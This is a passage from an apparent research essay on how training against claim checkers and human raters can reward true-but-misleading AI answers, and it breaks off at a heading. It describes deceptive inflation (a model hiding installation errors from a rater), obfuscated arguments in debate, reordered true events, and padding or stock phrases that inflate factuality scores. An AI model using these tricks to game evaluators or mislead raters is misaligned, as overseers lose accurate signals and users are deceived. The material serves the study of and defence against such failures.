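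The assumption that disclosure takes no effort is stronger than it seems. Grossman gives the counterexample of a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. Much of what a language model leaves out would also take a lot of explaining, so its absence proves little.

Raters most obviously fail to meet the condition of knowing what the model could have reported. A rater who thinks it equally likely that three studies exist and that ten exist will read three favourable results as odds of 1.4 to 1 in favour. Those odds are too high if the model hid seven studies and too low if it had only three to report. Milgrom mentions the case of an uncertain N but does not explore it. Omissions by a language model are also harder to interpret, because it may simply never have retrieved the three large migraine trials it left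 out.

Raters also don't know which way to correct. A salesman always wants to sell more, so a buyer can treat a gap in his account as bad news about the product. A policy is trained for approval, and the slant that wins approval may favour the extract with one rater and disfavour it with another. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision maker may be able to rely on interested parties even if those parties don't compete, but only if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Few people who rate answers for a living meet those conditions, and a standard claim score makes no allowance for suspicion about what an answer omits.

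If raters met these conditions, the result would apply even if the model did not reason strategically, because the raters would give incomplete answers lower ratings and training would make complete answers more likely.

Grossman also offers a remedy for cases where buyers cannot verify a car's quality but can observe whether it breaks down. The seller can offer a warranty, and buyers should think the worst of a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly hold back part of the reward until an answer's predictions come true or fail, although for many questions that would take far too long.

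### Choosing which facts to find

Even a perfectly informed sceptic can be persuaded if the speaker chooses what evidence to generate. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report its full outcome.

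An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't improve the judge's accuracy, which is 70%, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

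Unlike the apple seller, Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot conceal or distort a result once it is known. Being suspicious of omissions therefore doesn't help the judge, because the prosecutor reports every result. A model with search tools is in a similar position when it chooses its queries. It could report everything it found on the migraine extract and still have searched only for evidence of benefit. Unlike the judge, raters seldom know how the model designed its search. A judge who mistook the prosecutor's investigation for a fully revealing one would think every incriminated defendant was certainly guilty, when half are innocent. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses this framework to train models as persuaders.

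The prosecutor gains because the verdict switches from acquittal to conviction when the judge's probability of guilt reaches 50%. A rational judge's probability must average out to the prior, here 30%, whatever investigation the prosecutor chooses. If the prosecutor's reward were that probability instead of a conviction, no choice of investigation could raise the reward on average. This suggests asking raters for a probability instead of a thumbs-up, although the argument holds only for raters who know how the model chose its evidence.

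### Ratings based on part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, bring the rater's suspicions into the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their model, things happen in a sequence of states s, but the rater sees only observations O(s). From these the rater forms a belief B about what really happened and rates accordingly. The reward that training infers is

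G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where G is the true value and the sum runs over everything s′ that might have happened. Training thus maximizes how good the behaviour looks on average, given the rater's belief. Style-neutral rating fits this description if O(s) is the rewritten answer and s also includes the evidence that the model left out.

Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is optimal by these ratings but not in truth with one that is optimal in truth but not by the ratings. They prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater observes, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the first policy's results by more than the second's, which makes the first look better. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the first policy's results by less, but that policy sacrifices real value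 to make this impression.

Their examples involve software installation, where the rater sees only a log. In one, a model installs a graphics driver and then can try to install CUDA, a related toolkit, with or without a command that hides error messages. If the log has no message about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the model skipped the step or hid a failure. If the rater thinks hidden failures are unlikely, training produces a model that hides them. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the model turns on a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. If the rater is too suspicious of a silent log, training favours the detailed one.

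The one-sided migraine answer is a case of deceptive inflation. Scepticism can lead to a different problem, overjustification, which is missing from the models with free disclosure. If raters are very suspicious, a policy might learn to give a patient the dropout rate of every trial when two sentences would have been enough.

How suspicious a rater should be depends on how the policy selects facts. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows the exact policy, but they call that knowledge unrealistic. It is especially unrealistic during training, when the policy keeps changing. Suppose raters have learned that the starting model picks out favourable studies in one answer out of ten and otherwise reports three studies at random. They will reasonably read three favourable studies as odds of 2.7 to 1. Once the trained policy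 picks out favourable studies every time, the correct odds are 1.06 to 1, but a reward model fitted to the old ratings still scores the answer as if they were 2.7 to 1.

Developers could try to build the rater's belief into the reward model. In four tests with simulated raters, this led to the truly optimal behaviour three times, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Standard RLHF never led to it. The method requires knowing what raters believe, and even perfect knowledge may not be enough. When a CUDA installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the model was suppressing errors, so ratings of logs can never show how much the rater minds the suppression. A rewriter that deletes hedges creates the same ambiguity about whether raters value them.

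### Adding an opponent

If raters don't know what an answer leaves out, someone else could tell them. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which one wins the reward.

In the ten-study example, an opponent would report the unfavourable studies. With no limit on length, one side or the other has a reason to report each study, so the rater sees all ten without knowing how many exist or distrusting either side. This agrees with Milgrom and Roberts's finding that sufficiently opposed interests can substitute for a decision maker's own knowledge and sophistication.

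With a limit of three studies per side, a naive rater can go wrong in the other direction. Suppose the drug works and eight of the ten studies are favourable. The model reports three of these and the opponent reports the two unfavourable ones. Unfavourable results are rarer for a drug that works, so each counts for more, and the naive rater arrives at odds of 1.5 to 1 against a drug that the full evidence favours by 6.9 to 1. A sophisticated rater who knows that there are ten studies would notice that the opponent reported only two when three were allowed, and can infer that the other eight were favourable. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that outside the special cases, good decisions require both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

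The opponent also has to know the missing facts. Two copies of a model that never retrieved the large migraine trials cannot correct each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews debate experiments that support this. It reports that debate gave better judgments than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, which is the setting most like omission. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered on their own. The review also cites the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

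The 2026 study's result, given in its title, is awkward for developers who want to replace human raters with cheaper models. Each human participant judged only one debate, so other debates could not influence their judgment.

Those findings concern judging, but when debate supplies the training reward, the debaters can also adapt to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a strong model learns from the verdicts of a fixed, weak judge model, so any improvement in the reward has to come from the debate itself. As the title indicates, this reduced reward hacking, meaning high scores won without the intended quality, but debate is unlikely to eliminate it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* cites 2026 work in which training against a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics while the debaters also learned to hack the judge. It also cites a theoretical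 result that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a more diverse jury might reduce.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Opponents are good at supplying a missing fact but do worse against a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human judges and debaters and fixed several weaknesses in the rules. They had no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

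In the standard illustration, x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the claims about intervals is false but can't tell which. If the opponent challenges an interval, the dishonest debater divides it into smaller ones and claims that none of those contains a factor either.

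Claim-by-claim rating is vulnerable to the same trick. Suppose an answer reanalyses the migraine trials in 20 steps. One step is wrong and invalidates the conclusion, but nobody can tell which. Each step, judged alone, is 95% likely to be correct. A checker that passes any step that is more than 90% likely to be correct will give the answer a perfect factual precision of 1.00, even though its conclusion is certainly unfounded.

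People could require the model to write out every step in a form they can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the result may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. Splitting the argument and following only one branch avoids the length but brings back the problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. This repeats until the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge. The prover is rewarded in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly stated the error's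 direction.

In the simplest case, one of q subclaims is false and neither side can identify it. The estimator gives each a 1/q probability of being false. The prover most likely picks a true one, where the estimate is off by only 1/q, and so earns very little. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1/q², and the estimator still doesn't have to find the flaw.

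Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward down using about as much computation as the prover. The first guarantee assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Their example is the claim that most studies favour a drug when two-thirds of them do. Critical flaws would have to affect a sixth of all studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If all q steps of an argument must hold, ρ is q, and the protocol loses its advantage over checking everything. True but unstable arguments lose because the protocol cannot distinguish them from false ones.

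The number of subclaims per step must also be small. The bound on the estimator's effort grows as q · 2^(3q), so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. The theorem's present form is recent, because three of the authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

The protocol is more fundamentally limited in handling omission because it settles yes-or-no questions and the estimator introduces no evidence of its own. If the prover claims only that two small trials found a benefit, the estimator should give that claim a high probability, because it is true. The three large trials the prover left out start to matter when the question requires a verdict on the extract, because the prover must then also defend the claim that its list of trials is complete.

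## Tests of automatic checkers on misleading true statements

True claims can add up to a false picture, and a claim checker in ordinary use has no opponent to object when they do. Several research groups have measured how much this matters by building misleading texts from true statements and running checkers on them.

### True events in a false order

The most direct test is MontageLie, a benchmark introduced in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025). In the paper's example, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version reports the same events but puts the outing with John first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

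The benchmark's 1,303 items are based on summaries of literary texts and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, broke each summary into a chronological list of events. An algorithm shuffled the list, and the model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones before it. The four difficulty levels differ in the share of event pairs that are reversed: 80–90% at the easy level, 55–65% at medium, 30–40% at hard and 5–15% at extreme. An extreme item with five events, for example, reverses just one of its ten pairs. Human annotators read a sample of 50 items and found that at least 96% of the shuffled summaries at each level had changed the original meaning, while at least 98% had kept the events intact.

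Zheng and colleagues gave each checker the source text and had it score both the accurate and the shuffled summaries. They report the AUC, which is the chance that an accurate summary gets a higher score than a shuffled one. Random scoring would give 50%. FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and checks each one, averaged 50.45%. The best of the judges that read each summary whole reached 64.23%.

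Both of those checkers ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the gap of almost 14 points comes from the method, not the model's ability. "Amy went out with John" and "Mike was violent" are both true in either version of the story. The falsehood is in the relation between them, which no claim on the list contains. Splitting the two summaries produces much the same set of claims, and averaging ignores their order, so FActScore gave both summaries high scores.

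The whole-text judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well do better. A stronger model would not help FActScore much, because each claim it checks would still be true.

MontageLie also has a condition that bears on rewriting. GPT-4o-mini retold every summary, accurate or misleading, with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, while keeping its meaning. The judges' scores for the retold versions had nearly the same distribution as before. Zheng and colleagues count this in the judges' favour, since a good checker shouldn't react to mere retelling. It is less welcome news for style-neutral rating, because a misleading summary that fooled a judge would probably still do so after a faithful rewrite. (The retelling changed the narrative structure and not the tone or formatting, so the comparison is a loose one.)

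### Checking the order as well

Zheng and colleagues' repair, DoveScore, separates events from descriptive facts, such as how many hearts an octopus has. It checks both kinds against the source. It then sorts the confirmed events twice, once as they happen in the source and once as they happen in the summary, and compares the two sequences. The score is

α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

where S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that pass the check, S_EO is 1 minus the share of event pairs in reversed order, and α is the proportion of all facts that are events.

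| Checker | What it scores | AUC, easy | AUC, extreme | AUC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Small claims | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | Claims and event order | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

DoveScore scores almost 15 points higher than FActScore with the same underlying model, but only one point higher than the best whole-text judge, and it falls behind that judge at the extreme level. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that ordinary checking errors are large enough to hide a small reversal. Ten events make 45 pairs, and a summary that reverses four pairs has an S_EO of 0.91. If the checker wrongly rejects one event in an accurate ten-event summary, S_E drops to 0.90.

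DoveScore is also limited to catching true statements that mislead about the order of events. A migraine answer that dwells on the two small trials and mentions the three large ones in its last sentence would not lose points, because it makes no claim about when anything happened. A summary that left out Mike's violence would not lose points either.

Other recent checkers try to preserve the relations that splitting loses. *VeriFact* (2025) has a language model look for missing temporal and contingency relations and write an extra fact for each. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists causal, temporal and other relations before it splits a sentence. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to the facts it extracts.

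When a text states the relation outright, splitting it into separate claims can even help. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a gene variant called APOE4 increases two substances linked to Alzheimer's disease in nerve cells, "causing" the degeneration of certain neurons. The word in the evidence is "delaying". A checker accepted the sentence when judging it whole, apparently because the rest was true, but rejected the causal claim once it was split off.

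MontageLie's misleading summaries mostly lack connecting words like "because" that a checker could catch, since the instructions for writing them ruled out unnecessary transitional phrases. A policy trained against a checker that looks for stated relations could also drop "because" and leave two sentences side by side.

### Sound claims that mislead

Logicians call a conclusion sound if it follows validly from true premises. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that a sound claim can still mislead by implying something false or unsupported. Their example is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." If John decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are true, but most readers would get the order wrong and many would infer that the fight caused his decision.

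A single claim can mislead in the same way. If tariffs for France will go up, it is also true that tariffs will go up for France or some other European countries, but a reader would take the second statement to mean that other countries may be affected. Similarly, if a plant extract does not prevent migraine, it follows that it possibly does not. Telling a patient only that it possibly does not is logically sound, but gives them more hope than the evidence supports.

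*Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, a survey by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), treats misleading true statements as a real limit on logical methods. Soundness concerns what a sentence means, but whether the sentence misleads depends on what people infer from someone's saying it. Splitting a text into claims may preserve soundness while losing what made the text misleading. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no criterion for when splitting preserves even truth.

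Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists the inferences that readers would probably draw from a claim, a checker tests those too, and the score depends on how many pass. For the one-sided migraine answer, an obvious inference is that trials have generally found a benefit, which a good search could refute. The remedy addresses the problem directly, but Chan and colleagues have not tested it, and they expect models to sometimes generate irrelevant inferences. Training would also push a policy to exploit gaps in the list, since it would gain most from implications that readers notice and the expanding model misses.

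### Rumours assembled from true posts

The texts in MontageLie come from a random shuffle. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, instead searched for persuasive arrangements. They took 1,090 false or unverified rumours from six news events on Twitter. GPT-4.1-mini played three roles. The writer selected true material that made the rumour plausible, the editor cut it into posts and ordered them, and the director rejected anything the records did not support. The director also graded how strongly the posts seemed to support the rumour and sent weak drafts back for revision. The posts never presented the rumour as an established fact.

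One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death. From these, the model inferred that he had died first.

Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. They were mostly small or older models. Another model, acting as judge, read the posts and five earlier readers' reports and still accepted the rumours between 57.7% and 69.5% of the time, depending on which models had written the reports.

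For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 26.8% for a single prompt that did every step at once. The prompts and the number of model calls also differed, so revision may not account for the whole gap. Still, the director's loop is a small-scale version of optimizing for persuasion under a strict truth check, and it worked despite the check.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that warns a model when posts promote a conclusion that no single post establishes. It raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, partly by letting them answer "uncertain". The best accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 66.4% for a model that rejected every claim, since 158 of the 238 test claims were rumours. The monitor found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims, so a reward based on it would also penalize many honest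 answers that draw a conclusion from several facts.

### Omissions and evasive answers

To find an omission, a checker needs something to compare the answer with. A standard claim checker looks up only the claims an answer makes, so nothing would prompt it to look up a migraine trial that the answer never mentions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tests models on news previews that leave out essential background. Open vision-language models often failed to compare the preview with the full context. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) each describe a detector for news that compares an article with related material, and the second detector also writes out the missing fact.

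The question a statement answers matters as much as the wider context in judging whether the statement misleads. In an American perjury case, a lawyer had asked a Mr. Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he left out that he had also had personal accounts.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote misleading but true answers to 97 questions, with an honest and a false alternative for each. He used them to test truth probes, classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Across three small open models, the probes flagged 79–84% of the lies but only 47–57% of the misleading answers, along with 18–28% of the honest ones. Anthropic also says that lie detectors in general can miss misleading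 answers because they score only what a model asserts.

The probes did better when Berger trained and tested them on answers together with their questions. They then flagged 64–83% of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones. Claim extraction removes the question, because it rewrites each claim to stand on its own. For example, "The company had a Zurich account for six months" seems harmless to a reader who doesn't know what the lawyer had asked.

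### Higher scores for emptier text

The checkers described so far failed to lower the scores of misleading texts, and some can also be made to give worthless texts higher scores. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples of two tricks, which were stating things that are true of almost anyone and repeating safe facts in different words. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a FActScore of 54.0% for ordinary biographies, 83.0% for trivial ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% with trivial claims.

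Trivial or repetitive sentences can also offset errors in a text's score. Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies and then added sentences of this kind. With enough of them, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

The Core filter selects which claims count before the checker runs. It drops any claim that another selected claim implies and weights the rest by how surprising they are, given basic facts such as the subject being a person. A claim with a 99% probability given those facts gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a 1% probability gets 4.6. With Core, scores on the trivial biographies fell to 36.2% for Mistral and below 1% for GPT-2, while scores on the ordinary ones fell by only about four points.

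Core alone would not remove the three botanical facts from the padded migraine answer, because they are neither obvious nor repetitive. Its optional relevance test should remove them, and the answer would then lose the recall it gained from padding. If the padding were instead three true facts about how migraines arise, it might pass that test too. Jiang and colleagues say that Core cannot guard against every trick.

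In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) raised scores using text that made no claims. They looked for word pairs unusually common in high-scoring summaries and arrived at the phrase "the document discusses". On four of six metrics, this phrase alone scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding it to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's actual errors. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed when it was prompted to judge consistency directly, so the trick mainly affects older, specialized metrics. Still, finding the phrase required only the scores and no knowledge of how the metrics worked.

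### What reward these texts would earn

In all of these tests, a person or a prompted model made the misleading text on purpose. Whether training would produce such text depends partly on the reward it earns. FActScore gives shuffled and accurate summaries about the same score, so training on it alone creates no general incentive to shuffle. The incentive would have to come from somewhere else, such as an added quality judge that gives higher scores to tidy stories of cause and effect.

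Trivial claims score higher. If the reward were FActScore, a rise from 54% to 83% would multiply the odds of a trivial answer about 18-fold at the trained optimum, with β at 0.1. But training can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes gives, and Jiang and colleagues used handwritten examples to teach their models to make trivial claims. Padding has emerged in training, as in the answer about Leon Wildes that drifted into immigration law. The tests with shuffled events and rumours built from true posts establish that checkers can be exploited, but a policy would still have to discover how.

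## How far facts and omissions sway human readers

Training rewards a true but misleading answer only if the rater prefers it. Under style-neutral rating, the rater is usually a person reading plain text, so it matters how strongly content alone can sway a reader. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on how far language models can change people's opinions. These experiments measured opinions rather than ratings, but they are large, and several tested how persuasive a model remained when researchers kept it from using facts, falsehoods or friendliness.

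### More claims, more persuasion

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from the conversations.

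They also gave each model one of eight strategies at random. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models that their developers had trained for chat. The instruction may not help every model, though. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports significant but uneven effects from prompting, including a prompt to give factual support.

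Training for persuasion achieved larger gains, of up to 51%, and the method that worked closely resembles ordinary training on ratings. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn they sampled at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is best-of-n sampling, which at n = 12 has a KL divergence of only about 1.6 per reply. Even so, two open Llama models gained 2.3 points of persuasion on a baseline of 7.3. They also made about one more claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points, although the procedure selected replies only for predicted persuasion.

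Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate.

A claim-by-claim score would register those errors but might still go up. In round figures for GPT-4o, an answer with 10 claims is 78% accurate and one with 25 claims is 62% accurate. Precision is lower in the longer answer, but the number of accurate claims about doubles, from 7.8 to 15.5. VERISCORE's F1 score depends on K, the number of supported claims that earns full recall. With K at 15, the longer answer scores 0.77 and the shorter one 0.62. With K at 8, the longer answer still scores 0.77, but the shorter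 one scores 0.87. So a recall term meant to discourage thin answers can also reward adding many claims, even when a larger share of them are wrong.

The false claims themselves may have contributed little to the persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its inaccuracy rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive.

### What a faithful rewrite leaves in place

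A faithful rewrite removes bold type and friendly remarks but keeps every claim, so an answer with 25 claims still has 25. A developer could cap the number of claims, but then the policy or the rewriter has to choose which ones to keep. A policy trained to win approval will keep the most favourable ones, as the salesman in Milgrom's model does when he can report only k facts.

There is also some direct evidence that the things a rewriter deletes contribute little to persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-4 argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their average belief in it fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. In one variation, the researchers told the model to inform and not to persuade. Its opening messages were much less warm, scoring 1.4 standard deviations lower on a measure of rapport, but their factual content barely changed, and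 belief fell by 11.6 points. In another, they told it to be as brief as it could while still persuading. It used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and belief fell by 13.8 points.

The second variation is bad news for length corrections. The model cut half its words but only a third of its claims, so claims per 100 words rose from about 2.1 to 3.0. (The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so warmth and length may still matter somewhat.)

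A much tighter limit does reduce persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) held a persuading AI to the message length and response times of elite human debaters. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its persuasive effect, originally about 14 points, fell by 4.2. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, almost twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

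Confident wording did not explain why the AI beat the humans, either. The AI used fewer words like "absolutely" and "completely" than they did, but also fewer hedges. People also don't seem to discount a message because a machine wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between messages labeled as AI-written and those labeled as human-written.

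It is less clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a given reader. Readers might also take the number itself as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and the difference matters because the last effect would not apply equally to the two protocols. A checker that looks at one claim at a time avoids it, whereas a person who rates a rewritten answer sees all the claims together, and the rewrite may make their number more obvious.

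### Persuaders without facts, and persuaders without lies

In a further variation, Costello, Pennycook and Rand forbade the model to use evidence or reasoned argument. It still said that the conspiracy theory was false, but relied on analogies and appeals to the feelings of the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific empirical claim per conversation, against about 13 in the other variations. This was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Because the prompt removed facts, sources and reasoning together, we can't tell which of them mattered.

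*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In Canada, a model arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre won far fewer intended votes when it had to avoid facts. For his opponent Mark Carney, and for both Polish candidates, the loss was not statistically significant. But vote choice is a coarse measure, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe the loss of persuasiveness in both countries as dramatic.

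A restriction that allows the model to use only true claims is more relevant to claim decomposition. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. Ordinary GPT-4o raised and lowered belief by about the same amount. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new participants and told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Among its claims in favour of the theories, the share rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

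| Task and restriction | Shift without restriction (points) | Shift with restriction (points) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing against a conspiracy theory, no facts or reasoning (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) | 10.9 | 3.8 | 65% |
| Winning votes for Poilievre, no facts (Lin and colleagues) | 7.2 | 2.5 | 66% |
| Arguing for a conspiracy theory, accurate claims only (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues) | 11.9 | 4.6 | 62% |
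| The same, counting only conversations where the model did argue for it | 11.9 | about 7.6 | 36% |
| Arguing against a conspiracy theory, accurate claims only | 12.9 | 11.0 | 15% (not significant) |

The third and fourth rows differ because the model sometimes changed sides. In about 15% of conversations, it began to lay out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief then fell by 14.4 points. A policy under training would change sides less often if doing so reduced its reward, so the 36% loss is the better guide to how much a truth requirement weakens a persuader that keeps arguing for the theory.

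That leaves nearly two-thirds of the effect, mostly from true statements supporting mostly false theories. The truth-restricted model still made some false claims, but they can't easily explain all of the remaining effect. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model raised belief by about 5 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the model was paltering, or using truthful statements to create a false impression.

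The restriction still weakened arguments for the theories while leaving arguments against them about as strong as before, which gave the true side an advantage it had lacked. Accuracy mattered more here than in the political experiments, where fabrication had added nothing, probably because people can argue for either side of a tax policy with plenty of true facts, while few true facts support the claim that the moon landing was faked. The migraine extract, with its two small positive trials, falls somewhere between these cases.

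These results also come from a prompted model, which was not trained to mislead with true statements. Training could find the true statements that persuade best, which would increase the remaining persuasion. But telling a model to be truthful is a weaker control than checking its claims. In a commentary on the voting experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that persuasive models can spread inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A claim checker with access to outside evidence should let fewer inaccuracies through.

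### Half-truths and silence between people

People also palter, or mislead with true statements, and seem to find it easier to justify than lying. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) found that the tactic is common in negotiations and that many negotiators prefer it to making false statements. Negotiators who paltered tended to get better deals than honest ones, but they risked deadlock and a damaged reputation. Palterers defended themselves by pointing out that their statements were true, while their targets cared about having been misled. A claim-by-claim score measures only whether the statements are true. The damage to reputation also depends on the target finding out, and a rater who never sees the three missing migraine trials won't find out.

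In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) asked people to write truthful or false accounts of their recent activities. The liars included fewer details that an investigator could check. In related work, the same researchers warned people that someone would check their details, and the truth-tellers responded by adding checkable ones while the liars did not. This is a reason for a claim score to give no credit for inconclusive claims, since honest answers can then score higher by being specific.

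The analogy between suspects and models is limited. A suspect inventing an alibi has few true and checkable details to offer, whereas a language model can surround an invented clinic statistic with any number of true facts about the plant. The persuading models also were not penalized for checkable falsehoods, because nobody was checking during the conversation, whereas training a policy against a checker would penalize them.

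Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people treat silence as bad news, which the theory of disclosure depends on, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then guessed it. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, and the first player earned more for a higher one. Players revealed the high numbers but hid many of the low ones, whereas they would have revealed everything except perhaps the lowest number if everyone had reasoned like Grossman's apple buyers. Guessers who saw nothing tended to guess too high, though repeated feedback on the true numbers made them more sceptical.

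Scepticism was easy here because the guessers knew that a number existed, that the other player had seen it, and which way that player wanted to push them. Someone reading an answer about migraine trials knows none of this, so it would be surprising if they discounted omissions more reliably than the guessers did. The effect of feedback suggests a remedy. After raters score an answer, a developer could show them what it left out.

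### From readers to raters

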